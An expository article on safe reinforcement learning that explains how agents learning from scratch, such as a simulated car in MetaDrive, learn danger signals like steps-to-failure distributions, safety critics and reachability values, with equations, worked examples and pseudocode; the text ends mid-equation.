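# Learned safety representations in reinforcement learning without prior safety information

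## What does the agent know at the start, and what counts as danger?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number that scores the result, and changes its behaviour to collect higher scores. In some tasks, errors can do harm, and the field of safe reinforcement learning tries to limit that harm. Many of its methods rely on something people supply in advance, such as recordings of competent behaviour or a cautious controller that can take over in an emergency.

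Other agents have to learn about danger by themselves. While such an agent learns its task, it also learns to predict from its current state how likely or how near failure is. This learned prediction is a danger signal. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) produce one with a neural network that estimates how many steps remain until the next failure and passes the estimate to the part of the agent that chooses actions.

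### A car that cannot drive yet

*MetaDrive* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021) introduced a simulator in which a car has to learn to drive among other vehicles. For safety experiments, the simulator also scatters traffic cones and broken-down cars on the road. At each time step, the agent receives a *state*, a list of numbers that describes the situation. In *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection* (2022), most of that list is a laser-like scan of 240 values reaching 50 metres around the car. The agent then returns an *action*, here a steering value and a throttle or brake value. The rule that turns states into actions is the *policy*. In practice it is a neural network, and learning means adjusting its weights.

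The *reward* is the score for each step. According to MetaDrive's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*, the car by default earns points for the distance it gains along its lane, plus a small bonus for speed. It gets 10 points for arriving and loses 5 for leaving the road or crashing. An *episode* is one drive, which ends when the car arrives, leaves the road, crashes or runs out of time. A *trajectory* is the ordered record of an episode's states, actions, rewards and any costs, and the *return* is the sum of its rewards.

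The policy's weights are random at the start, so the car's steering and braking are unrelated to the road, and it will crash often. The state doesn't identify the cluster of short distances on the left of the scan as a lorry, or indicate that hitting a lorry is bad.

### Rewards, costs and a limit

The simplest way to discourage crashes is to subtract points for them, as MetaDrive's default reward does, but it is hard to choose how many. OpenAI, quoted in VentureBeat (2019), gives the example of a taxi agent that may accept many collisions if the reward for each trip is high enough and it can still complete its trips. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) add, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, that a designer cannot work out beforehand what level of safety a given penalty will produce. The agent will be reckless if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if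 it is too large.

Their preferred alternative, by now the standard one, keeps harm out of the reward and counts it separately. A *cost function* marks which states or actions count as harmful and by how much, and the designer sets a *cost limit*, the highest expected total cost per episode that is acceptable. A task of this form is a *constrained Markov decision process*. In the notation of Mani and colleagues, lightly adapted, the agent looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

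$$
\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]
\quad\text{subject to}\quad
\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^{t}C(s_t)\Big]\le\beta .
$$

Here $\tau$ is a trajectory that the policy produces, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and $H$ is the length of the episode. $R$ is the reward, $\beta$ is the cost limit, and $C$ is the cost, which is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number just below 1, makes later steps count slightly less. Ray and colleagues leave it out in their benchmark, so with a cost of 1 per unsafe step, the second sum is the number of unsafe steps in an episode. Mani and colleagues set the limit at 1 for the driving task.

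The constraint applies to the average cost, so a single episode can exceed the limit. Suppose the limit is 1 and the car drives nine episodes without incident, then scrapes along a row of parked cars for ten steps in the tenth. Its average cost is exactly 1, which meets the limit. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) makes the same point about an industrial process with a maximum temperature, where the formulation keeps the expected cost down over many episodes but does not forbid any particular overheating. A stricter constraint could require the car to avoid unsafe states at every step, or to do so for a whole episode with probability at least $1-\delta$ for some small $\delta$. As *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) points out, many algorithms for constrained Markov decision processes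 guarantee neither.

The numbers also depend on the chosen scale. MetaDrive assigns a cost of 1 to a collision. *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (Keswani and Bhattacharyya, 2025) uses the same simulator but assigns 2. A cost limit of 1 would allow an average of one colliding step per episode on the first scale and one every two episodes on the second.

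### Old experience and new

Algorithms differ in which trajectories they learn from. An *on-policy* algorithm uses only data produced by the current policy. It needs a fresh batch after each round of updates because data collection and learning are tightly coupled (*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, 2026). An *off-policy* algorithm can also learn from data produced by earlier versions of the policy. It keeps past experience in a *replay buffer*, where each entry holds a state, the action taken there, the reward, the next state and a flag for whether the episode ended. At each learning step, it draws a random sample of these entries.

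*Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes two advantages of replay. The agent can reuse each entry many times, and random sampling breaks up the runs of near-identical moments that make training unstable. Reuse matters a great deal when the rare, harmful events are crashes, because the agent can learn more from the record of one crash without having to crash again. But *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that, for replay in general, old entries may come from a policy very different from the current one. For example, after a car learns to brake, its buffer still contains crashes from before it learned.

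### Starting from nothing

"Without prior safety information" means here that the network that predicts danger and the network that chooses the agent's actions both start from random weights. All their data come from the agent's own attempts at the task. Mani and colleagues ran their main experiments this way.

Some start with demonstrations. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (2025) asks for two kinds beforehand: examples in which the agent reaches its goal, and examples in which it breaks the rules on purpose, so that the learner can see where the boundary runs. Others start with recorded data and turn them into a model of the dynamics, that is, of how one state leads to the next. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, train such a model on an initial dataset and let the agent rehearse its failures inside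 the model. On a task in which a cart must balance a pole while travelling to a goal, the agent then failed at most once per training run in the real environment. (Two of the three comparison algorithms could not use the dataset, so they got an equal amount of practice first, and the count of their failures began only afterwards. The third received the dataset as well.)

A third kind of head start is a safe fallback policy. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a cautious policy that takes over whenever the cost so far, plus a pessimistic forecast of the cost to come, would reach the limit. A designer could also tell the agent where the hazards are. Mani and colleagues do this in a small preliminary experiment on a grid-shaped island, where the agent receives its distance to the nearest water, but their actual method doesn't give the agent this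 information.

An agent that starts without any of this information faces limits that theory can partly identify. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) cites a result that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can guarantee both that it stays within its cost limits in every episode and that its average gap to the best policy closes over time. This holds even for problems with a single state and a few actions, because in the first episode the agent has no evidence about any policy's cost, so whichever one it tries may be unsafe. The usual remedy is to assume that the agent knows one harmless policy, often a "do-nothing" policy. Doing nothing is safe for a parked car but arguably not for a car in the middle lane of a motorway, and an agent with random weights could not tell the two cases apart.

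*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) shows how much knowing that one harmless policy helps. If the agent knows a policy whose expected cost is strictly below the limit, one algorithm keeps every episode's policy within the limit with high probability. If the agent knows only that such a policy exists and what its expected cost is, a second algorithm keeps the total excess over the limit below a constant that does not grow with the number of episodes. Both results apply to problems small enough to list every state in a table, so they do not cover a car with a 240-value scan. For deep networks, *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes that an agent without full knowledge of its environment or perfect prior knowledge will inevitably break the safety requirement some of the time while it explores.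 The useful question about an agent that starts from nothing is therefore how often it will fail in training.

Before its first episode, the agent has no information about which states lead to failure, but human judgement still goes into its design. Designers choose the sensors, and some choices help a lot. In the navigation tasks of Mani and colleagues, the scan gives the type and distance of the nearest object in each direction, so the agent can tell a hazard from a button, though it has to discover which of them is harmful. People also set the cost limit and decide how many steps ahead the predictor forecasts.

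### Someone still has to say what failure is

The agent finds out about a failure after it happens. Mani and colleagues assume that every unsafe state either incurs a cost or ends the episode. This is a modest requirement compared with a map or a fallback policy, but a person must still write the rule that assigns the costs, and such rules have gaps.

MetaDrive's documentation, for example, lists a cost of 1 for hitting a person, but the code printed below that list, for the basic driving environment, checks only whether the car has left the road, hit a vehicle or hit an object. A danger signal learned from the costs in this code alone would not count hitting a pedestrian as dangerous. The end of the episode could fill the gap, since hitting a person ends the episode by default. But reaching the destination also ends it, and an agent that treated every ending as a failure would learn to avoid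 its goal, so someone has to specify which endings are failures.

Most of these rules also don't distinguish degrees of harm. Brushing a cone and colliding head-on both have a cost of 1, which Mani and colleagues list among the limits of their method. Ray and colleagues discuss the broader objection that errors in a cost function can make an agent unsafe just as errors in a reward function can, so constraints only move the problem of specifying what people want. They respond partly that cost functions could also be trained on human judgements. The failure labels would then be learned, whereas in the basic setting they are fixed and come from outside.

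### Safe while learning, or safe afterwards

Researchers distinguish *training safety*, which concerns the total failures while the agent learns, from *final safety*, which concerns how often the finished policy fails. They separate the two because an agent that crashes thousands of times in training can still end up driving carefully. An agent can also crash rarely in training because it hardly moves, which makes it useless.

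Ray and colleagues measure the first by the cost rate, which is the sum of all costs in training divided by the number of steps, and the second by the average cost per episode at the end. The two measures can differ widely, as their results on 18 simulated navigation tasks show. By the end of training, PPO-Lagrangian, an algorithm that adjusts the penalty for costs as it trains, had an average excess over the cost limit that was 2.6% of the excess of the same algorithm without constraints. Its cost rate over the whole of training was still 24.5% of the unconstrained figure. The gap overstates the violations, because some of the remaining cost was within the limit and therefore allowed, but much of the damage still happens before the policy performs well. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the cost rate can also hide very high costs early in training if the run is long enough.

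Without prior knowledge, it is easier to make the deployed agent safe than to keep it safe during training. Eisele and colleagues observe that methods for final safety often need very little prior knowledge, whereas methods for safety during training typically rest on strong assumptions. *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), for instance, reports policies with no violations, but only after learning has converged.

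Failures during training hurt nobody in a simulator, but Ray and colleagues expect that some tasks, above all those involving people, will prove too hard to simulate and will push training into the real world, where every failure is real. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) expresses the hope that a self-driving car could learn to avoid accidents without having to experience them. An agent with no prior safety information cannot quite do that, because it has to have an accident before it can learn about them, but it can try to learn from fewer. Mani and colleagues therefore report failures or costs during training alongside task performance, while Keswani and Bhattacharyya score finished policies on 1,000 traffic scenarios held back from training.

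The agent therefore has to learn simultaneously how to drive, which states lead to a crash, and how to use that knowledge when it picks an action. It learns the danger signal only from states the policy has visited, and those states change as the driving improves. The policy also has to start using the signal while the signal's values are still close to random.

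## How does an agent turn its own trajectories into a prediction of danger?

After an episode, the agent can count how many steps separated each state from the next failure. Mani and colleagues use these counts as training labels. Their *steps-to-cost model* is a neural network that takes in a state and returns a probability distribution over the number of steps until the next unsafe state. Training it requires no extra episodes, because the agent already produces the trajectories while learning its task.

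The network's output then becomes part of the policy's input. Mani and colleagues call this method Safety Representations for Policy Learning (SRPL) and add it to several existing algorithms.

### Counting backwards from the failure

Suppose a drive lasts 100 steps, numbered 0 to 99. The car clips a cone at step 30 and hits a van at step 90, and the simulator lets it continue both times. Afterwards the agent goes through the record backwards, keeping track of the last failure it passed, and labels each state before a failure with the number of steps until the next one. The state at step 89 gets the label 1, and the state at step 60 gets 30. The state at step 31, just after the cone, gets 59 because the next failure is the van.

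The model only predicts a fixed number of steps ahead, called the *safety horizon*, $H_s$, which Mani and colleagues set at 40 for driving. Any larger count becomes 40, so the states at steps 31 to 50 all get the label 40. The states after step 90 also get this label because no later failure is on record. A label of 40 can therefore mean that the next failure is exactly 40 steps away, that it is further off, or that none was recorded.

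The unsafe states also need a label. Keswani and Bhattacharyya, who apply the method to recorded traffic, label them 0. Mani and colleagues define the label as the number of actions before the agent meets an unsafe state, but the sum in their loss starts at 1, so a state labeled 0 would add nothing to the sum.

Both teams group neighbouring labels into bins to keep the output short. Mani and colleagues use bins of 4, so labels 0 to 3 share the first bin and 4 to 7 the second. Their horizon is 80 steps for navigation tasks, which gives 20 numbers, and 40 steps for the other tasks, which gives 10. Keswani and Bhattacharyya look 60 steps ahead in bins of 2. This gives 30 numbers, a modest addition to the 120 distance readings and 12 readings of the road's edges that their policy already receives.

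Grouping the labels into bins loses some detail at both ends of the range. In Keswani and Bhattacharyya's version, the last bin holds the labels 58, 59 and 60, so the network cannot distinguish a crash 58 steps ahead from no crash. The first bin holds 0 and 1, so the network also cannot distinguish a car in the middle of a collision from a car one step before it.

The whole procedure fits in a few lines. This version follows Keswani and Bhattacharyya's rules for labels and bins, with `H` for the safety horizon and `b` for the bin size:

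```
after each episode with states s[0..n-1] and costs c[0..n-1]:
    next = infinity
    for t = n-1 down to 0:
        if c[t] > 0: next = t
        label = min(next - t, H)
        bin   = min(floor(label / b), H/b - 1)
        store (s[t], bin) in the buffer

at intervals:
    draw a random batch of (state, bin) pairs
    adjust the network to lower -log(probability of bin, given state)

to choose an action:
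    danger = network(state)
    action = policy(state joined with danger)
```

If failure ends the episode and the task has no separate cost, the last state can be given a cost of 1. If the agent sees camera images, Mani and colleagues first compress each image into a list of features, then add the danger numbers to that list.

The network is small. Mani and colleagues give it the same shape as the policy, usually two hidden layers of 64 units. Keswani and Bhattacharyya use a larger one and report an average of 52 milliseconds per prediction. They consider this minimal, though a car at 100 kilometres per hour travels about 1.4 metres in that time.

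### What the network learns from the labels

The network's last layer produces one raw score per bin. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1: if $z_i$ is the score of bin $i$, the probability of that bin is $e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Mani and colleagues train the network with the negative log-likelihood. Write $q_k(s)$ for the probability that the network gives to the label $k$ in state $s$. The loss on one labelled state is then

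$$
-\sum_{k=1}^{H_s} y_k \ln q_k(s) .
$$

Here $y_k$ is 1 if the state's label is $k$ and 0 otherwise, so the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the observed label. With bins, $k$ counts bins instead of steps. An untrained network with 20 bins assigns each a probability of about 0.05, so its loss on any sample is about 3.0. Training raises the score of the correct bin and lowers the others.

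Take a state that the agent has seen in ten past episodes. Failure followed after 3 steps in four of them and after 5 steps in one, and the other five had no failure within the horizon. If the network gives these outcomes the probabilities $p_3$, $p_5$ and $p_{\text{safe}}$, its total loss is

$$
-4\ln p_3-\ln p_5-5\ln p_{\text{safe}} .
$$

Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the loss is lowest when the ratio of count to probability is the same for all three outcomes, that is, when $4/p_3 = 1/p_5 = 5/p_{\text{safe}}$. This gives the distribution (0.4, 0.1, 0.5). A sample with failure after 3 steps has a loss of $-\ln 0.4\approx 0.92$, the rarer failure after 5 steps has a loss of 2.30, and a safe sample has a loss of 0.69. The average over the ten samples is 0.94. A network that underestimated the danger and predicted (0.2, 0.1, 0.7) would average 1.05.

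The best prediction is therefore the list of observed frequencies. Mani and colleagues note that in a small grid world, the model is equivalent to a table of these frequencies for each cell. A car with hundreds of sensor values almost never encounters the same state twice, so the network has to group states that look alike. This lets it predict danger in states the agent has never visited, but it may also group states that differ in important ways.

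The frequencies describe what the agent did, which can differ from what it could have done. If a car narrowly passes a lorry forty times without touching it, it collects forty "safe" labels. The loss also ignores the order of the bins. If failure came after 5 steps, predicting 9 steps gives no lower a loss than predicting no failure.

### Why not a single probability?

A simpler design predicts only the probability that the agent will stay safe for the next $H_s$ steps. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, train such a model for a simulated four-legged robot. The training label is 1 if the episode continues through the horizon and 0 if the robot fails. They use the number of steps to the failure only to give nearer failures more weight, since a distant fall is weaker evidence about the present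 state.

That probability would be 0.5 in the example of the ten episodes. It would also be 0.5 for a state that led to a crash after 38 steps in five episodes out of ten, even though a driver in the first state has to brake immediately and a driver in the second has time to finish overtaking. An average wouldn't help either, because with a horizon of 40, the average label in the example is 21.7 steps, which isn't close to the label of any of the ten episodes.

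Mani and colleagues argue that a single number cannot capture immediate risk, later risk and uncertainty about what the agent will do next. They tested this with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), an algorithm that tries to respect the cost limit at every update. CPO did not improve when they gave its policy a single estimate of how likely failure was, but it did when they gave the policy a distribution over the number of steps until failure. Both the estimate and the distribution were learned for the current policy only.

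Their explanation is that CPO already estimates expected costs internally, so a single number added nothing new. If that is right, the test shows only that a single number is redundant for an algorithm of this kind. One helped a great deal in *Arrive and Survive* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026), where robots learn to reach goals without such a cost estimate. The method adds a small network that estimates the chance of survival, giving near steps more weight than distant ones, and uses its output to score actions. With this addition alone, a simulated humanoid stayed upright for 397 steps on average, up from 114.

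### How far ahead, and how finely?

Mani and colleagues varied the horizon and the bin size on the driving task. With bins of 2, longer horizons raised the success rate and lowered the total cost, up to about 50 steps. Beyond that, both levelled off and performance got slightly worse. With the horizon fixed at 40, smaller bins improved success and safety.

They suspect that the slight decline with a longer horizon comes from the extra numbers it adds to the policy's input. But halving the bin size adds just as many numbers as doubling the horizon, and smaller bins helped. Extra numbers seem to have been useful when they described the near future in more detail, but not when they described the far future. This fits the assumption behind the short horizon, that an agent mostly needs to know about near-term danger.

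Distant labels may also be harder to learn from, because many decisions lie between the state and the failure. Ju and colleagues trained their robot on flat ground and then tested it with stronger pushes, including on uneven terrain. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, gave the best compromise, and 50 steps tended to do worse. They attribute this to noisier training data and to longer forecasts becoming too cautious under unfamiliar conditions. Their system uses the forecast to correct the robot's actions directly, so excessive caution may do more harm there than in a policy that can learn to ignore its danger input.

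The 50-step figure may not generalise, because Mani and colleagues ran their ablations on only one task and a step lasts longer in some simulators than in others. Their main driving experiments used bins of 4, although their ablation favours finer bins, so the main results may understate what the method can do. Keswani and Bhattacharyya cite this ablation as their reason for using bins of 2 and a horizon of 60.

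### Episodes that stop before anything happens

Labels are less reliable near the end of a drive that reaches its time limit without a failure. The state three steps before the end gets the label 40 because no failure was recorded after it, and this is the same label given to a state from which the car drove safely for 40 steps. But the agent observed only 3 steps, and the car might have crashed on the fifth if the simulator had kept running.

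Statisticians call an observation like this *right-censored*. The event had not happened when the observation stopped, so the true waiting time is longer than the recorded one by an unknown amount. Survival analysis, which studies the time until events such as deaths or breakdowns, has standard ways to handle such data. *PhAIL* (2026), a benchmark for real robots, treats timeouts as censored because "the policy was working when we stopped watching it".

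If an episode reaches its time limit with no failure near the end, the last $H_s$ states all have censored labels. With a horizon of 80, that is 8% of a 1,000-step episode and 80% of a 100-step one. When these labels are wrong, they are always too high, so the model will tend to underestimate danger. As the policy improves, more episodes reach the time limit and the share of censored labels grows. The bias need not grow with it, though, because a better policy would also have failed less often in the unobserved steps after the time limit.

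If the episode instead ends because the car has arrived, the car can no longer crash on that drive, so "safe" is the correct label for that task.

Survival analysis corrects for censoring by counting each observation only for as long as it lasted. In the version of Maystre and Russo, in *Temporally-Consistent Survival Analysis* (2022), the central quantity is the *hazard* $h(k\mid x)$, the probability that the event happens at step $k$ after state $x$, given that it has not happened earlier. The probability of lasting beyond step $k$ is then

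$$
S(k\mid x)=\prod_{k'=1}^{k}\bigl[1-h(k'\mid x)\bigr].
$$

If two of the five failure-free episodes in the ten-episode example hit the time limit after 4 steps, the agent is still observing all ten at step 3. Four fail at that step, so the hazard is 0.4. By step 5, four have failed and two have run out of time. One of the remaining four fails, so the hazard is 0.25. The probability of failure at step 5 is therefore $0.6\times0.25=0.15$, and the probability of staying safe is 0.45. The original labels gave 0.1 and 0.5.

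The steps-to-cost model could use this correction without any change to the network. For a state that the agent observed for $c$ steps without a failure, with $c$ smaller than the horizon, the loss would become

$$
-\ln\sum_{k>c} q_k(s)
$$

instead of $-\ln q_{H_s}(s)$. For the car three steps before its time limit, the network would lose credit only for probability that it had placed on a failure within those three steps. Neither the loss of Mani and colleagues nor Keswani and Bhattacharyya's pseudocode does this. Both treat every state without a later failure as safe for the full horizon.

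Reinforcement learning researchers already use such corrections, but mainly to predict success. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues, 2026) takes a survival model that predicts the time to reach a goal and extends it to agents that learn online. *ChronoSRL* (2026) reuses that paper's hazard network and describes its training. An example that reaches the goal contributes the log-probability of arriving at that particular step, while a censored example contributes only the log-probability of not arriving within the time window.

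In *Failure Forecasting Boosts Robustness of Sim2Real Rhythmic Insertion Policies*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also forecast success, for a robot fitting a wrench onto a nut. They collected 10,000 simulated episodes with a fully trained policy and marked the failed attempts as censored. When success within the coming window looks unlikely, the robot lifts the wrench and tries again.

Less work has treated failure this way. *Reinforcement Learning For Survival, A Clinically Motivated Method For Critically Ill Patients* (2022) estimates the hazard of death within the next time step and uses the survival probability in place of a fixed discount factor. Predicting one step ahead largely avoids the problem, since it requires only one step of observation. But the data are patients' records, and the method requires the hazard model before reinforcement learning begins.

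The closest case is the survival network of Li and colleagues, which is trained alongside the policy and learns from the agent's own failures. For each training example, they draw a random number of steps and label the example by whether the agent survived that long. If the time limit comes first, they count the agent as having survived. They identify this as right censoring, acknowledge that it can make survival look too likely, and leave the correction to future work. With their discount factor of 0.99 and limit of 1,000 steps, censoring would affect roughly one label in ten in an episode that runs to the limit.

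Their humanoid results don't show how much harm this does, because the humanoid usually fell long before the time limit. Their four-legged "ant" would be a better test, because it survived for 911 of 1,000 steps on average in the simplest task. None of these works applies the censored loss to the number of steps until failure while an agent learns its task from scratch, so nobody has measured how much it would help the steps-to-cost model.

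Another remedy comes from reinforcement learning itself, where estimates of future reward have the same flaw. An agent that treats the time limit as a real ending assumes that no reward would have followed. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) proposes replacing the missing future reward with the agent's own estimate for the last state.

Maystre and Russo do something similar with survival forecasts. Their algorithm observes whether the event happens at the next step and takes the rest of the forecast from its prediction for the next state. The forecast for a state near the time limit can then use data from similar states that the agent observed for longer in other episodes. However, errors can spread from one prediction to the next. Maystre and Russo prove convergence only for a restricted class of models, although their algorithm converged in every experiment they ran. *Deep End-to-End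 Survival Analysis with Temporal Consistency* (2024) extends the idea to deep networks and reports that separating the speeds of its two updates helps.

### A long track to disaster

Mani and colleagues describe a case in which their own model fails. An agent enters a long one-way track that leads to an unsafe state. The entrance is already very dangerous because the agent can no longer avoid that state once it enters. The model rates the entrance as safe, however, because the unsafe state is many steps away.

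Suppose the track is 200 steps long and the horizon is 80. At the entrance the label is 80, the same as in an open field, and it stays at 80 for the next 120 steps. Then it begins to fall, and the model predicts the disaster more and more precisely. These correct predictions come too late to be useful, because the only decision that mattered was whether to enter the track.

More experience would not help, because each trip down the track would produce the same label of 80 at the entrance. The censored loss would not help either, because the agent observed each failure and the cap at the horizon then removed it from the label.

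A longer horizon would solve this case if it exceeded the time between the last chance to avoid the failure and the failure itself. With bins of 4, a horizon of 200 gives 50 numbers, and the last 200 states of every episode that reached its time limit would have censored labels. On the driving task, extending the horizon beyond about 50 steps also brought no improvement.

Mani and colleagues consider such tracks atypical of robots and other agents that move through the physical world. The half-second horizon that worked best for Ju and colleagues' robot fits this view, at least for falls. The view is less convincing for slower failures. A drone that has flown too far to return on its remaining battery is on such a one-way track, and it may stay in the air for thousands of steps.

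The survival estimate of Li and colleagues has no fixed horizon, so it would fall at the entrance. With a discount factor of 0.99, a certain failure 200 steps ahead lowers the estimate from 1 to about 0.86, but so would a 14% chance of failing at the next step with no danger afterwards. The steps-to-cost model distinguishes these two risks, but only if the distant one lies within its horizon.

The policy can learn to avoid the track even if the danger signal gives no warning at the entrance, because it still receives the original state and learns from rewards and costs. It would probably have to reach the end of the track a number of times first.

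## What other danger signals can be learned, and whose behaviour do they describe?

The danger of a state depends partly on what the agent does next. A car drifting towards a kerb is much more likely to crash if the driver is asleep than if the driver is attentive. Any numerical measure of danger must therefore be based on an assumption about the agent's future behaviour. The assumption may be that the agent keeps following its current policy, acts as it did in its past records, or acts as well as possible from now on.

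### Four moves on a ledge

Suppose an agent on a grid stands on a ledge, where one of its four possible moves takes it over the edge. A policy that picks moves at random falls on the next step with probability 0.25, and a policy that never makes the fatal move falls with probability 0. If the agent's records contain equally many visits to the cell from each policy, one visit in eight ended in a fall. A model trained on these records learns a probability of 0.125, which is not correct for either policy.

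The differences grow over more steps. Suppose the ledge is long, so that every harmless move leads to another cell of the same kind. The random policy then survives ten steps with probability $0.75^{10}$, or about 0.06.

| Assumed behaviour | Falls on the next step | Falls within ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| Careful policy | 0 | 0 |
| Even mixture of their records | 0.125 | 0.47 |
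| Best possible policy | 0 | 0 |
| Policy that tries to fall | 1 | 1 |

All five rows describe the same cell.

### Safety critics

A safety critic is a network that estimates the discounted probability of failure after a given action in a given state. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, train one with a Bellman equation, which expresses the risk now through the risk one step later. Let $I(s)$ be 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere. Then

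$$
Q(s,a)=I(s)+\bigl(1-I(s)\bigr)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s',\;a'\sim\pi}\bigl[Q(s',a')\bigr].
$$

The value is 1 in an unsafe state, where the episode ends. Elsewhere it is the average risk of the next state $s'$ and next action $a'$, multiplied by the discount factor $\gamma$. A guaranteed failure $k$ steps ahead therefore gives a value of $\gamma^k$. Training moves the network's output towards the right-hand side of the equation for each recorded step, so the critic can learn without waiting for the episode to end.

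The assumption about behaviour is the term $a'\sim\pi$, which means that the agent chooses its next action using the policy $\pi$. On the long ledge with $\gamma=0.9$, the fatal move has a risk of 0.9 under any policy. A harmless move has a risk of 0 if the agent is careful afterwards, but 0.62 if it moves at random afterwards, because it will then probably fall soon.

This difference matters because Srinivasan and colleagues' method, SQRL (Safety Q-functions for Reinforcement Learning), uses the critic to rule out actions. The designer sets a risk threshold, and the agent gives zero probability to every action whose estimated risk exceeds it and chooses among the rest. With a threshold of 0.2, a critic trained on random behaviour would rule out all four moves on the ledge, including the three harmless ones.

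Srinivasan and colleagues describe this problem. Data from the random policy at the start of training can make even a cautious action look unsafe, because risky actions followed it. They therefore train the critic on a small buffer of recent trajectories from the policy with the veto applied. On the ledge, that policy no longer makes the fatal move, so the risk of a harmless move falls to 0 and the threshold separates the harmless moves from the fatal one.

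The definition is circular because the critic's estimates determine which actions are allowed, and the allowed actions determine what the critic learns. Training can still correct risk estimates that start too high. If every action's estimated risk exceeds the threshold, the agent takes the action with the lowest estimate. On the ledge this would be a harmless move, and training on such moves would gradually lower the estimates.

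SQRL first trains its critic in a practice environment where failures are acceptable, then carries it over to the real task. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot practised running at 0.3 metres per second and then had to learn to run at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time while learning, and about three times as often when it used the same algorithm without a critic. In another test, a simulated hand had to rotate a cube. The hand dropped the cube less often with SQRL than with any other method, but it performed the task better with the version that had no critic.

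Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, do without the practice environment. Their critic learns alongside the policy from a signal that only marks whether a failure has occurred. (Their walking robot is an exception to starting from scratch, since its policy already knows how to stand.) A critic this new makes errors in both directions, and an underestimate can cause a failure. They therefore push the estimates upwards with an extra term in the loss:

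$$
\alpha\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\bigl[Q(s,a)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\;a\sim\pi}\bigl[Q(s,a)\bigr]\Bigr)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Bigl[\bigl(Q(s,a)-\text{target}\bigr)^2\Bigr].
$$

Here $D$ is the replay buffer, and the target is the right-hand side of a Bellman equation for failure. The weight $\alpha$ controls the amount of caution. The first term rewards the network for assigning high risk to actions that the current policy would choose and low risk to actions in the buffer. The two effects cancel for an action equally common under the policy and in the buffer. The extra caution therefore applies mainly to actions that the policy now favours but the agent has rarely tried.

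To choose an action, the agent draws 100 candidates from its policy and takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. The critic also constrains the policy's updates to keep the average estimated risk under a limit. Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove a bound on the probability of failure after each update. The more the critic overestimates risk, the tighter this bound becomes. In simulated navigation, pushing and walking tasks, the method's failure rate was up to 50% lower than that of earlier safe exploration methods. Failures still occurred with the limit set to 0, mainly because the critic was inaccurate early in training.

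Both critics estimate danger under a policy that the agent actually follows. SQRL's critic does this with the veto in place, and the conservative critic adds a margin to its estimate. For a careful agent on the ledge, the conservative estimate would probably be somewhat above 0.

### The best the agent could do

A critic trained on a poor policy cannot distinguish states where failure is unavoidable from states where the policy acts badly. A random policy almost always fails on the long ledge, where a careful agent would be fine. It always fails on the one-way track of Mani and colleagues, but so would every other policy. A reachability value distinguishes the two cases because it is defined for the best possible behaviour from the current state onward.

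Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, start from a *harm function* $h(s)$, which is positive in unsafe states and larger for worse violations. For a robot near a person, it could measure how far the robot's body reaches into a protected zone. Each policy has a peak harm, the highest value of $h$ along its trajectory. The reachability value is the lowest peak harm that any policy can achieve:

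$$
V^{*}(s)=\min_{\pi}\,\sup_{k\ge 0}\,h(s_k),\qquad s_0=s .
$$

If this value is 0 or less, at least one policy can stay safe forever, and the state is *feasible*. The version for a single action again has a Bellman equation:

$$
Q^{*}(s,a)=\max\Bigl\{h(s),\ \min_{a'}Q^{*}(s',a')\Bigr\}.
$$

The minimum over $a'$ replaces the safety critic's average over the policy's actions. On the ledge, let $h$ be $-1$ on firm ground and $+1$ after a fall. The fatal move has the value $+1$ and the other three moves have $-1$. The cell's value is the minimum of these, $-1$, so the cell is safe however badly the agent has behaved there.

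The minimum is hard to learn because it can depend on actions the agent has never tried. Zhang and colleagues train a second network to propose the least harmful action and sometimes let it control the robot, so that the data include its choices. *FISOR*, the method in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (2024), instead works from a fixed dataset and uses a loss that gives more weight to recorded actions that turn out less harmful than the current estimate. If the weights are 0.9 for these actions and 0.1 for the others, the estimate for the ledge settles at about $-0.93$. An ordinary average of the four moves would give $-0.5$.

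In theory, the reachability value solves the problem of the one-way track. Every continuation from the entrance leads to failure, so the entrance has a positive value at any distance. But Zhang and colleagues train their network with a discounted target,

$$
y=(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\max\bigl\{h(s),\,Q(s',a')\bigr\},
$$

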